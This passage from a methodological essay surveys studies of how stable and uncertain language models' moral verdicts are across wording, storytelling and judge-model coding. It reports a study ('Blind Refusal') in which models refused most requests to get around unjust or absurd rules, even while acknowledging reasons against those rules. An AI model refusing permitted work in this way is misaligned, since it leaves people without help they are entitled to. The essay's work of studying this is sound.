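A small average bias is better evidence of robustness when the model is close to an even split on many dilemmas, because a bias would be easy to see there. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to an even split on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and its word bias was still close to zero. This is fairly good evidence that it is robust to the words "yes" and "no", although its verdict attachment was 0.22. Gemini 3 Flash was close to an even split on only three dilemmas, so its small average bias is little evidence of how biased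 it would be on harder cases.

Decisiveness differs from the readout temperature, which the study inferred from samples of two open models, Nemotron and Qwen. With reasoning on, the readout temperature stayed the same, but s fell from 0.295 to 0.129 for Nemotron and from 0.270 to 0.145 for Qwen. For Nemotron, a stance of 0.3 would produce the favoured verdict about 73 percent of the time without reasoning and 91 percent with it. The verdicts became sharper because of how the model turned its stance into an answer, which an experimenter could not have found by changing the sampling temperature.

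Reasoning affected the commercial models differently. In the word-bias fits, s fell from 0.22 to 0.03 for Claude Opus 5 but rose from 0.22 to 0.27 for GPT-5.5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, m and s both fell by about 60 percent, so their ratio barely changed. On a dilemma where Haiku rated both actions equally, the fitted split would favor the action endorsed by "no" by 75/25 without reasoning and 77/23 with it. Reasoning reduced the number of dilemmas on which the bias mattered, but the bias may be just as strong on evenly balanced dilemmas.

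A model may write little or no reasoning even when the setting requests it. Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort wrote no reasoning tokens on 99.1 percent of calls, and Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 8,000 tokens typically wrote seven. Anyone comparing reasoning with no reasoning should record how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### Choosing and weighting question forms

The order of the options, the labels, the answer words and the direction of the question are the features most likely to bias the answer, so it makes sense to vary them first. Testing every combination lets the effect of each feature be measured separately. Two orders, two sets of labels and three wordings make 12 forms, and running each form 20 times makes 240 runs per scenario.

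Two sets of labels are worth using because label bias varies between them. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 5 had a bias of 0.32 toward B over A on the yes-no study's scale, but almost none between 1 and 2. Words are even riskier as labels than letters or numbers. Sonnet 4.6 had a bias of 0.39 toward "I do not" over "I do", compared with 0.05 between the two numbers.

When the number of runs is limited, adding forms is usually more useful than repeating the same ones. The yes-no study compared each model's stance across equivalent rating questions, and for the median configuration, about 90 percent of the variance came from the form and 10 percent from random sampling. Sampling error matters more for one-word verdicts near an even split, so each form still needs enough runs to estimate its entropy.

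Scherrer and colleagues point out that the analyst chooses how to weight the templates, and that different weights can change the conclusions. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of the time in the A/B and Repeat templates but only 50 percent in Compare. Equal weights give a pooled refusal rate of 77 percent and an entropy of 0.78 bits. Without Compare, the figures are 90 percent and 0.47 bits. This problem is realistic because most of the MoralChoice models were more uncertain in Compare than in the other templates.

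The two orders should have equal weight, so that position bias cancels as far as possible. The weights for wordings depend on the purpose. An experimenter who wants to estimate what users will see would weight the wordings by how often people use each one, though nobody has good data on this for moral questions. For an experimenter looking for indecision, equal weights for clearly different types of wording are easier to defend. Ten near-copies of one sentence should share the weight of a single type, or they will dominate the average. A table of results for each form of the question lets readers apply their own weights.

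Correcting a single dilemma with an average bias from other dilemmas is unreliable. The yes-no study fitted Haiku's biases on a first set of dilemmas and used them to predict the biases on ten new ones. The average predictions were close, at -0.44 against an observed -0.49 for the word effect, but predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only 0.20 with the results. The forms therefore have to be balanced within every scenario.

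It is also best to mix the forms throughout testing. Between June and August 2026, one measure of order bias in Sonnet 4.6 fell by about half, although the model's name hadn't changed. If an experimenter had run one order in June and the other in August, the change over time would have looked like an effect of order.

### Checking that paraphrases keep the meaning

A changed verdict counts as instability only if the question still means the same thing. "Assist in suicide" and "help her die peacefully" could describe the same act, but the second adds that the death will be peaceful and leaves out a word that many people associate with wrongdoing. A model that changes its verdict between the two may be responding to a real moral difference in the descriptions.

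The safest edits leave the story unchanged. In the yes-no study, the approve and oppose prompts differ in a single word, but the two words may not be exact opposites. A person who is torn could honestly answer "no" to both questions, so Sonnet 4.5's yes-no contrast could be a sign of indecision. But a model that honestly rejected both statements should also have chosen the letter that stood for "no", and Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was close to zero with letters. With 1 and 2 as labels, there was a small pull toward the negative answer (-0.13), so indecision may explain a little of the contrast but not most of it.

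Rewriting the whole question avoids relying on "oppose", but creates more chances to change the meaning. The rewritten questions in the study had to state each action positively, with no negations or new facts, and then pass an independent check. An experimenter can add a blind test by showing readers both versions and asking whether a person could reasonably answer them differently. If readers can describe such a person, the pair belongs in a test of moral sensitivity instead. A second language model can screen many paraphrases, but people should still check the ones that change verdicts most.

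Clear cases can also help check whether a new wording has kept the question's meaning. If the new wording makes a model less likely to brake for a pedestrian, the wording is probably confusing or the answer format has failed. A wording that passes this check may still have changed the meaning, because a small change in emphasis could alter a close decision without affecting an easy one.

### Consistency without conviction

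A model can be perfectly consistent and still completely undecided. If it refuses in exactly half its runs in all six forms, the distributions match and its question-form consistency is 1. Consistency of the most likely answer has the same weakness, since a model that favours refusal by 51 to 49 in every form would give the same answer each time at temperature 0. Zhou and colleagues found that Phi-2 came close to this, with high consistency but notably low confidence in both clear and ambiguous scenarios.

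High consistency and low entropy together are better evidence of a settled verdict, but only for the forms tested, which might all share a bias. If every version describes one option as acting and the other as doing nothing, a model that always prefers doing nothing will choose the same option however the two are ordered or labeled. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that three handwritten templates in English don't cover the ways people ask questions. A model could give the same verdict on all three and still change it when someone else narrates the story.

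A stable verdict also does not show how strong the reasons behind it are. A model might have learned to refuse any request that mentions suicide, so rewording the request without changing the topic would not change its answer. An experimenter can test for this by changing the moral facts while keeping the form fixed, for example by making the mother's pain treatable in one version and untreatable in another. If the model is equally likely to refuse both, its consistency may come from a fixed response to the topic, and reveals little about how it weighs mercy against the rule against killing.

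## Varying how the story is told and how the task is set

People who bring a moral conflict to a chatbot describe it in their own words, leave things out and add their own opinions. An experimenter can imitate this by editing the story, or can keep the story the same and change the instructions that come with it. The meaning of a different verdict depends on what the experimenter changed.

| Change | In the mother's case | What a changed verdict can mean |
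|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | It rained on the day she asked | Chance, a close decision, or sensitivity to any change in the text |
| Retelling | A neighbour tells the story instead of the child | Any of these, or a response to what the teller's position implies |
| New evidence | She has asked every week for a year | A reasonable response to the evidence, or suggestibility |
| Different task | The model gives advice instead of choosing a label | The model may have answered a different question |

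A model may be right to change its verdict when given new evidence. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report that three open models contradicted themselves in up to 78 percent of comparisons between related questions. But the questions differed slightly in moral tension as well as in style, so some of those contradictions could be sensible distinctions.

### Eleven versions of each conflict

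Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested all of these changes on 2,939 posts that people wrote on r/AmItheAsshole between January and March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced eleven edited versions of each post:

- Three surface edits removed a background sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant sentence.
- Six persuasion cues added a statement such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".
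- Two point-of-view versions retold the story without Reddit's vocabulary, one in the first person and one in the third.

Four models judged every version once, at a temperature of 0.4, for a total of 129,156 judgments. They also judged each original three times, and the most common verdict served as the reference. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from the reference, followed by the results of three changes to the task. The researchers tested these changes on 100 unedited posts.

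| Model | Three reruns not all alike | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view | Explanation first | System prompt | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 | 51 |
| All | 8.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 55 |

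Two reviewers checked 100 edited stories and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. One reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 stories and the other in 8, but their 75 percent agreement rate implies that only one story was flagged by both. Unintended changes are evidently hard to spot, and they could account for some of the flips.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the first column of results as the noise floor and conclude that the effect of surface edits falls largely within it. That is true of the averages, but GPT-4.1 changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts after surface edits, compared with a noise floor of 3.9 percent.

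The two rates also measure different things. The noise floor counts a story if any of three runs disagrees, whereas a flip compares one new run with the majority of three. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p and the other with probability q, chance alone produces these rates:

three runs not all alike: 3pq

one new run differs from the majority of three: pq(1 + 4pq)

For an 80/20 split, the two rates are 48 and 26 percent. The second rate is always between one third and two thirds of the first, so anyone subtracting the published noise floor first has to multiply it by the ratio of the second rate to the first. With five possible verdicts, this is only an approximation.

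GPT-4.1's 3.9 percent becomes 1.3 to 2.6 percent, so noise doesn't account for 4.7 to 6.0 points of its surface flip rate. DeepSeek's 13.4 percent becomes 4.5 to 8.9 percent, so its 8.2 percent surface flip rate could be entirely noise. Across all four models, flip rates exceed noise by about 2 to 5 points for surface edits and 19 to 22 points for changes in point of view. Surface edits therefore probably had a small effect.

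A better method is to run the edited version repeatedly too. Let D be the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts, and let p and p′ be the probability of refusal before and after the edit. Then:

D(original, edited) − ½[D(original, original) + D(edited, edited)] = (p − p′)²

Suppose an edit lowers the refusal rate from 80 to 50 percent. A run of the original and a run of the edited version will then differ 50 percent of the time. Two runs of the same version will also sometimes differ, and this noise floor is 32 percent for the original and 50 percent for the edited version. Subtracting only the original's noise floor from the difference between versions leaves 18 points, but half of that appears because the edited version is noisier. Subtracting the average of the two floors, 41 percent, leaves 9 points, or 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 drop in the refusal rate. With this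 many runs, reporting the 30-point drop itself is simplest.

### Point of view and the amount of rewriting

Researchers need to compare an edit's effect with the effect of ordinary rewording, as well as with the variation between reruns. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1 percent. In a second experiment, two Llama models made triage decisions, and 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style exceeded sampling noise. Twelve of the 14 disappeared when Yang and colleagues compared them with paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. These paraphrases may have altered the meaning slightly, which would make the test too strict.

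The amount of text changed also matters. On one triage question, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent when it altered 60 percent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva limited most surface edits to about a tenth of the story, while a third-person retelling changes nearly every sentence. Some of the gap between 7.5 and 24.3 percent could therefore come from the amount of rewriting. They did not control for this with a heavy paraphrase that keeps the narrator's voice.

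The first-person version is close to that control, because the original posts were already in the first person. It removed the Reddit slang, ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" and used different answer labels. It still changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, compared with 27.3 percent for the third-person version. The difference is only about 6 points, and even that may not come from the narrator's voice, since the third-person version also had to use neutral language.

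Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative. The models may instead be responding to Reddit's vocabulary and labels, which would explain the results at least as well. Someone can be at fault without being an "asshole", so the new labels may also have changed the question.

### Additions that carry evidence

Most of the persuasion cues add a sentence, so the surface edit that adds an irrelevant sentence is a useful control for them. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about the weather, changed 8.1 percent of verdicts. Adding a claim that everyone supported the narrator changed 9.1 percent, and adding an admission that the narrator had behaved this way before changed 12.1 percent. The content of these two cues therefore accounts for roughly 1 to 4 percentage points.

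The direction of the changes is more informative. Surface edits moved verdicts about equally in both directions, but saying that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. That share also rose by 1.9 points when narrators insisted they had done nothing wrong.

One post shows how hard it can be to interpret such a change. A man's girlfriend often gets severe anxiety from caffeine. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure, and she felt judged. Given the original post, three of the four models found no one at fault, and one blamed the girlfriend. The edited version replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three models then blamed him, and Claude 3.7 called him "paternalistic". Of the 26 flips recorded for this story, 24 changed whether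 he was blamed.

The edit removed the man's doubt but left the events unchanged. A person could reasonably judge a man who is sure he was right more harshly than one who asks whether he was. The models may have been undecided, but these flips alone can't establish that. Repeated runs of the original and flips after irrelevant edits would be better evidence of indecision.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested 22 models on 302 of the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, with additions that carried more moral weight. The additions spelled out the harm that breaking a rule would prevent, described the suffering vividly, or turned the strangers affected into relatives. Most additions shifted the models 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. Spelling out the harm had the largest effect on most models, while 132 people surveyed on 20 of the scenarios responded most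 to the family relationship.

How far a model shifted on average did not depend on how strongly it had favoured following the rules. Responsiveness to new evidence is therefore a poor measure of indecision, at least when comparing models. The study did not test irrelevant edits as a control, but general sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to shift nearly every model in the same direction.

### Which verdicts change

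The spread of verdicts on an original story modestly predicted whether edits would change its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found correlations of 0.23 to 0.49 when they measured the spread, as entropy, over runs 2 to 15 and used run 1 as the reference for detecting changes. Separating the runs kept one odd verdict from inflating both measures, but using a single run as the reference adds noise, which probably weakens the correlation. An experimenter could reduce that noise by taking the reference verdict from runs 1 to 5 and the entropy from runs 6 to 15. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, but the lower range is safer to cite because it comes from the split-run test.

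Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. "No one at fault" changed 54.0 percent of the time and "everyone at fault" 50.6 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for verdicts against the narrator and 8.9 percent for verdicts against the other party. The ranking is more trustworthy than the figures, which are inconsistent. Elsewhere the paper gives 30.2 percent for "no one at fault". It also reports an overall flip rate of 12.4 percent, but the four category rates imply at least 18 percent, since 55.6 percent of the original verdicts blamed the other party.

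Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the ranking to moral ambiguity, which is plausible, but the labels may also contribute. Most changed verdicts moved to "other party at fault", the most common label, and a switch to it from "no one at fault" still leaves the narrator blameless. The narrator's blame stayed the same in 72 percent of GPT-4.1's flips, compared with 22 percent of Qwen's. Two flip rates are therefore worth reporting, one for the exact label and one for whether the narrator is to blame.

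### Changing the task

The last three columns show results from changing the task without adding moral evidence. The model explains its view before giving a verdict, receives its instructions in the system prompt, or sees the story without any instructions. With 100 stories per model, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model on reruns, but it changed 39 percent of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system prompt. Claude changed 11 percent. Low entropy under one set of instructions therefore doesn't show that a verdict will stay the same under another. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that a restructured prompt is effectively a new measuring instrument, whose reliability needs its own test. On that view, the changed verdicts show that two instruments disagree, which could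 be because of the instruments themselves or because the model is undecided.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the task is set up matters more than any edit to the story. Their sample exaggerates the difference because they used GPT-4.1's answers to select an equal number of stories for each of four verdicts. Verdicts against the other party are by far the most stable, but they make up only a quarter of this sample, compared with more than half of the full set. Even so, having the model explain first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, slightly fewer than the point-of-view versions changed in the full set.

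The 55 percent figure for unstructured advice needs the most caution. The models gave no verdict in 21 percent of these replies, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. A judge model, identified as GPT-4.1-mini in the paper's text but as Gemini in a note, assigned the replies to the five verdicts. On 59 replies chosen to include many ambiguous ones, two people agreed with each other 68 percent of the time, while the judge model agreed with them 48 and 56 percent of the time. It classified 40 percent of the replies as having no verdict, while the two people did so for 15 to 19 percent. Much of the 55 percent could therefore be classification error.

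The judge model was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether the narrator was to blame. Its agreement with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79 to 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With unstructured prompts, 775 verdicts in the full sample changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 100 changed the other way. If indecision were the only cause, these numbers should have been closer. The open format itself seems to favour the narrator, perhaps because a model given a personal story without instructions tends to offer support and practical advice.

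Reasoning models had the same problem. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts across the three structured set-ups. In the fairest comparisons, between versions of the same base model, the share of stories that got the same verdict in all three set-ups rose with reasoning from 67.8 to 69.2 percent for Claude and from 58.6 to 61.3 percent for DeepSeek.

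### Indecision or suggestibility

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tested the effect of adding text unrelated to the moral question. The researchers took 30 short narratives from a psychological database: ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative. One negative narrative describes a foul-smelling drunk grabbing your sleeve at a station, and one neutral narrative describes untangling your hair after a party. The researchers put each narrative before a MoralChoice scenario, joined the two with the word "Later", and measured the probabilities of the answer tokens with the options in both orders. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the action that follows the moral rule.

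| Model | Clear, no added text | Clear, neutral text | Clear, negative text | Ambiguous, no added text | Ambiguous, negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 | 63.9 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 70.9 | 70.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of more than 30 percent even in clear cases, is a relative change for Llama alone, whose score fell from 96.2 to 66.5 (29.7 percentage points). Neutral text lowered the score by about 20 points, and pleasant text had a similar effect. Most of Llama's shift therefore came from putting an unrelated story before the question, which suggests that the added text made it worse at following the task. Qwen is a better example of suggestibility, since neutral text barely changed its score and negative text lowered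 it by 12 points.

These shifts are poor evidence of indecision. The models were almost certain about the clear cases before the researchers added distractors. For all four models, the average shift was smaller in the ambiguous cases than in the clear ones, but it should have been larger if distractors worked by tipping close decisions. This comparison isn't conclusive, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average. An experimenter should therefore also report the average size of the shift per scenario, ignoring its direction.

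Distractors can also have large effects on longer stories. On 250 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, Qwen3-4B gave an average probability of 48.5 percent to blaming the narrator. Adding neutral text to the system prompt lowered that average to 22.1 percent, and adding negative text lowered it to 12.4 percent. GPT-4.1's average barely changed, from 6.1 percent to 5.7 percent with neutral text and 5.4 percent with negative text.

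A model's verdict can change even if the model still recognises the same moral considerations. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, added the same narratives to the start of 1,000 generated cases and asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features. The number of features listed often changed, but their content stayed much the same, according to an automatic comparison of meaning. Kilov, Hendy and Yanik Guyot (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had earlier found several models significantly worse than people at picking out relevant features among irrelevant details. Neither result shows how a model weighs the features it finds.

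Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context reduced Qwen's drop in clear cases from 12 points to 2, but slightly increased the drops for Gemma and Llama. Reasoning also helped Qwen in a test on 50 clear scenarios, where negative text lowered its score by 7 points without reasoning and by 1 point with it.

Qwen's written reasoning suggests another explanation for the shifts. In one case, the reasoning included the possibility that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and so influenced the decision. The question in the prompt was "Which of the following would you do?", and Qwen seems to have treated this as a request to predict a person's behaviour. A bad mood is relevant to that prediction but not to what the person ought to do. Running the same scenarios with "Which of the following ought you to do?" would test this explanation.

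## Extracting verdicts from free-form answers

When a model gives free-form advice, someone has to label each reply with the verdict it contains before counting the verdicts. Labeling mistakes can make the model look indecisive.

Some researchers restrict a model's replies to make them easy to classify. The prompts in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* required a clear stance in at most 50 words. This restriction removes hedged and conditional replies, which could show that a model is undecided.

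### Writing a codebook

A codebook lists and defines the categories, or codes, that a reply can fall into, and gives rules for borderline cases. In one example, a charity can afford either a year of counselling for 40 teenagers (option A) or the burial-ground repairs it promised the families (option B).

| Code | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | Favours the counselling, even with regrets | "Fund the counselling and apologise to the families." |
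| Recommends B | Favours the repairs, even with regrets | "Keep the promise, hard as that is on the teenagers." |
| Conditional | Makes the verdict depend on a fact missing from the question | "If the repairs can wait a year, fund the counselling. If not, do the repairs." |
| Presents both sides | Discusses the considerations without favouring an option | "The promise matters, and so do the teenagers." |
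| Refuses | Doesn't engage with the choice | "I can't advise on this." |

A compromise, such as doing half the repairs, needs a sixth code. Separate codes for "conditional" and "presents both sides" also help, because only a conditional reply names a missing fact that the experimenter can then supply.

Entropy over the codes has to appear alongside the share of replies in each code. If all 20 replies present both sides, the entropy is 0, the same as for a model that recommends the repairs every time.

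A reply's reasons need to be coded separately from its recommendation. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) studied requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They coded whether each reply helped, refused outright or deflected, and separately whether it recognised the reasons against the rule. The models refused 75.4 percent of 14,650 requests. In 57.5 percent of cases, they engaged with the reasons against the rule but still declined to help, a pattern that a single scale from refusal to agreement would not have shown.

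### A reply that two coders label differently

Suppose a model replies: "Many people would put the teenagers first, and that's understandable. But the charity gave the families its word and should keep it unless they agree to wait. Ultimately, this is a decision for the trustees."

One coder might choose "recommends B", because the charity did make the promise and nothing suggests that the families have agreed to wait. Another might choose "conditional", because the question leaves open whether they would agree. If the model gave this reply in all 20 runs, the first coder would report a settled verdict, and the second would report a verdict that depends on one more fact. If each coded ten of the replies, the combined results would show an even split, with 1 bit of entropy, even though all 20 texts were identical.

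Two rules in the codebook would make the reply count as recommending the repairs. Under the first, a recommendation still counts if the reply mentions an exception that the question gives no reason to expect. Under the second, it still counts if the reply closes by saying that the decision belongs to someone else. Another analyst could reasonably choose different rules, so researchers should publish the codebook with the results.

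Some replies will remain ambiguous under any rules. For those, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting people mark every label they consider reasonable. The study tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The usual method picks the judge that best matches a single human label. It chose a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed several reasonable labels. With moral advice, an analyst can compute the entropy under each reasonable reading of the ambiguous replies and report the range.

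### Rules, judge models and human coders

Simple text-matching rules work when the prompt fixes the answer format. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) took the first occurrence of "Option A" or "Option B" as the answer and passed any reply with neither to GPT-4o-mini, which returned "A", "B" or "Unclear". Fewer than 2 percent of the replies were labeled unclear. In open advice, the same rule would wrongly record "A" for a sentence like "Option A is tempting, but I'd choose Option B."

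A judge model, meaning a second language model that assigns replies to codes, can handle such sentences. It should receive the question, the reply and the codebook, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. Two people then have to check its work:

1. They independently code the same sample of perhaps 200 replies, without seeing the judge model's codes or knowing which model wrote what.
2. They calculate their agreement, for instance with Cohen's kappa, discuss the disagreements and revise the codebook.
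3. They code a fresh sample, because the revised rules were written to fit the first one.
4. They compare the judge model with each of them on the fresh sample, code by code.

The sample needs extra replies from the rarer codes, or the error rates for those codes will be estimated from only a few cases. If the two people still disagree often after step 3, high agreement between the judge model and one of them is weak evidence that the model codes replies correctly.

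Judge models also add noise of their own. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta repeated prompts, added random strings to them and swapped the order of two arguments. Nine recent models each changed between 2 and 9 percent of their classifications on average, on items chosen because judges were likely to be unsure about them. Coding each reply several times reveals this noise but not the mistakes a judge model makes every time, so it can't replace the human check.

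### How classification errors create uncertainty

Suppose a model recommends the repairs in every run, and a judge model misclassifies 10 percent of replies as recommending the counselling. The results show a 90/10 split, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, although the model's verdict never changed. The table shows how the same error rate, applied in both directions, affects other splits.

| True split | Apparent split | True entropy (bits) | Apparent entropy (bits) |
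|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 90/10 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| 95/5 | 86/14 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 80/20 | 74/26 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judge model's errors distort measured uncertainty most when the model being tested is decided, as most recent models are on most questions. A study could therefore report moderate uncertainty across a whole question set when nearly all of it came from the judge model.

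If the error rates are known, an analyst can undo their effect on the split. Let s be the share of replies coded as recommending the repairs, q_B the share of true repair recommendations that the judge model codes correctly, and q_A the same for the counselling. Then:

true share = (s + q_A − 1) / (q_A + q_B − 1)

When both rates are 0.9, an observed share of 0.90 is corrected to 0.80/0.80 = 1, and an observed share of 0.74 is corrected to 0.64/0.80 = 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which comes from medical screening, and adds a confidence interval that accounts for error in both the estimated rates and the sample.

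That second source of error is easy to underestimate. Suppose people hand-code 100 replies for each verdict and find that the judge model classified 90 percent of each set correctly. For a fully decided model, the 95 percent margin on the corrected share is then about 7 percentage points, no matter how many runs there are. The analyst couldn't rule out a 93/7 split, which has 0.37 bits of entropy. A less accurate judge model widens the margin by shrinking the correction's denominator, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 if the judge is right only 70 percent of the time on each verdict.

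Errors can also make a model look more certain than it is. Suppose a model recommends repair in 80 percent of its answers and counselling in 20 percent. If the judge model codes every repair recommendation correctly but codes 20 percent of the counselling recommendations as repair, the measured split is 84/16, and the entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.63 bits. The formula therefore needs a separate rate for each verdict.

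A judge model's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the formula's denominator for judge models marking answers to exam questions. For one judge, the denominator on biology questions was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using the same error rates for two models can lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which scores higher, as happened in one of Fiedler's tests.

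The error rate probably also varies between questions, because hedged replies are harder to classify and contested questions are likely to attract more of them. An average error rate of 10 percent might be 2 percent on clear questions and 30 percent on contested ones. Correcting with the average would then leave classification error in the results for contested questions, where an experimenter could mistake it for the model's uncertainty. The correction is therefore safer for an average over many questions than for a single dilemma. It also assumes that each reply has a correct code. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state that they take human disagreement to be absent or already resolved, which isn't true of the charity reply until a codebook rule resolves it.

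### Scoring refusals and invalid answers

Replies without a verdict also need a scoring rule. Suppose that in 20 runs one model recommends the counselling 9 times, recommends the repairs once and refuses 10 times, while a second model refuses all 20 times.

| Scoring rule | Entropy, 10 refusals in 20 (bits) | Entropy, 20 refusals in 20 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the refusals | 0.47 | No estimate |
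| Give refusals their own category | 1.23 | 0.00 |
| Count each refusal as half a vote for each option | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The third rule, which MoralChoice used for invalid answers, inflates measured uncertainty because it assigns the highest possible entropy for two options to a model that always refuses.

The 1.23 bits in the second row combine 1 bit from whether the model answers at all with half of the 0.47 bits from the 90/10 split among its answers, since it answers in only half of the runs. Reporting the two separately is clearer, as a refusal rate of 50 percent and an entropy of 0.47 bits among the ten remaining replies. Replies that present both sides should also be reported separately, because *Who Gets the Kidney?* is right to treat indecision as a meaningful outcome, and dropping them would discard the most direct evidence of it.

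Dropping invalid replies does little harm when they are rare and spread evenly over the questions, but they can be concentrated in a few questions even when the overall rate is low. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, only 4.3 percent of the main trials carried a refusal flag, but the great majority of those came from the two dilemmas about a vet. When many replies to one question are missing, a range is more accurate than a single figure. With 10 refusals in 20 runs, the share favouring the counselling could be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent, depending on what the model would have said if pressed.

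The flag can be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 121 flagged replies in the same study, and in 118 of them the model discussed the moral question but declined to answer on a numeric scale. Of these, 81 concerned assisted suicide. Counting those 81 as refusals would wrongly suggest that the model avoids the subject.

### Semantic entropy

A fixed list of codes assumes that the experimenter knows the possible verdicts in advance. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, groups the replies by meaning instead:

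1. Sample several replies to the same question.
2. Put two replies in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and take the entropy over the groups.

In one example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits over wordings but 0.47 bits over meanings. The original gives 0.94 and 0.33 because it uses natural logarithms.

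Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the method to find answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They drew ten replies per question and had GPT-3.5 judge whether one entailed another. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy ranked a correct answer as more certain than an incorrect one 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for entropy over wordings. A version that counts the replies in each group worked about as well and needs no token probabilities. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the method on newer models, including GPT-5.2, and concluded that it ranks answers well but estimates absolute probability only coarsely.

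All of these tests used questions with known answers, most of them short and factual. Moral advice usually contains reasons as well as a verdict, and the grouping rule applies to the whole reply. Suppose ten replies all recommend the repairs, five because of the promise and five because neglecting graves is disrespectful. Neither kind of reply entails the other, so they form two groups with 1 bit of entropy, even though all ten give the same verdict. A program that compares whole replies might also group two long ones that discuss the same considerations and differ only in the last sentence, where they give opposite verdicts.

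Farquhar and colleagues found that their method sometimes split answers too finely. Asked when a television service had launched, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date, and the program counted these as different meanings. A similar moral pair is "you must help her" and "you may help her". The first entails the second but not the reverse, so the standard rule separates them. For paragraph-length biographies, the researchers used a looser rule that accepted entailment in one direction if neither text contradicted the other. That rule would merge the two moral answers. The right choice depends on whether the experimenter wants to distinguish an obligation from a permission.

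The biography test also set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half the replies to a question contained a word such as "unknown" or "unclear". This rule is sensible for a person's date of birth, but it could overstate uncertainty on moral questions, where a reply with a firm recommendation may well begin with a statement that the prognosis is unclear.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each reply to one sentence stating the recommended action before grouping, or to replace the entailment question with "Do these replies recommend the same action?" Researchers can then compute a separate entropy for the reasons. The sampling settings also need to change, because Farquhar and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, which can remove rare verdicts.

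### SaGE and what followed

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure moral consistency from free text. They took 10,000 moral questions from an existing collection, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and put the resulting 50,000 questions to 11 models. A language model then turned each question-answer pair into a "rule of thumb", a general judgment such as "you should keep your promises".

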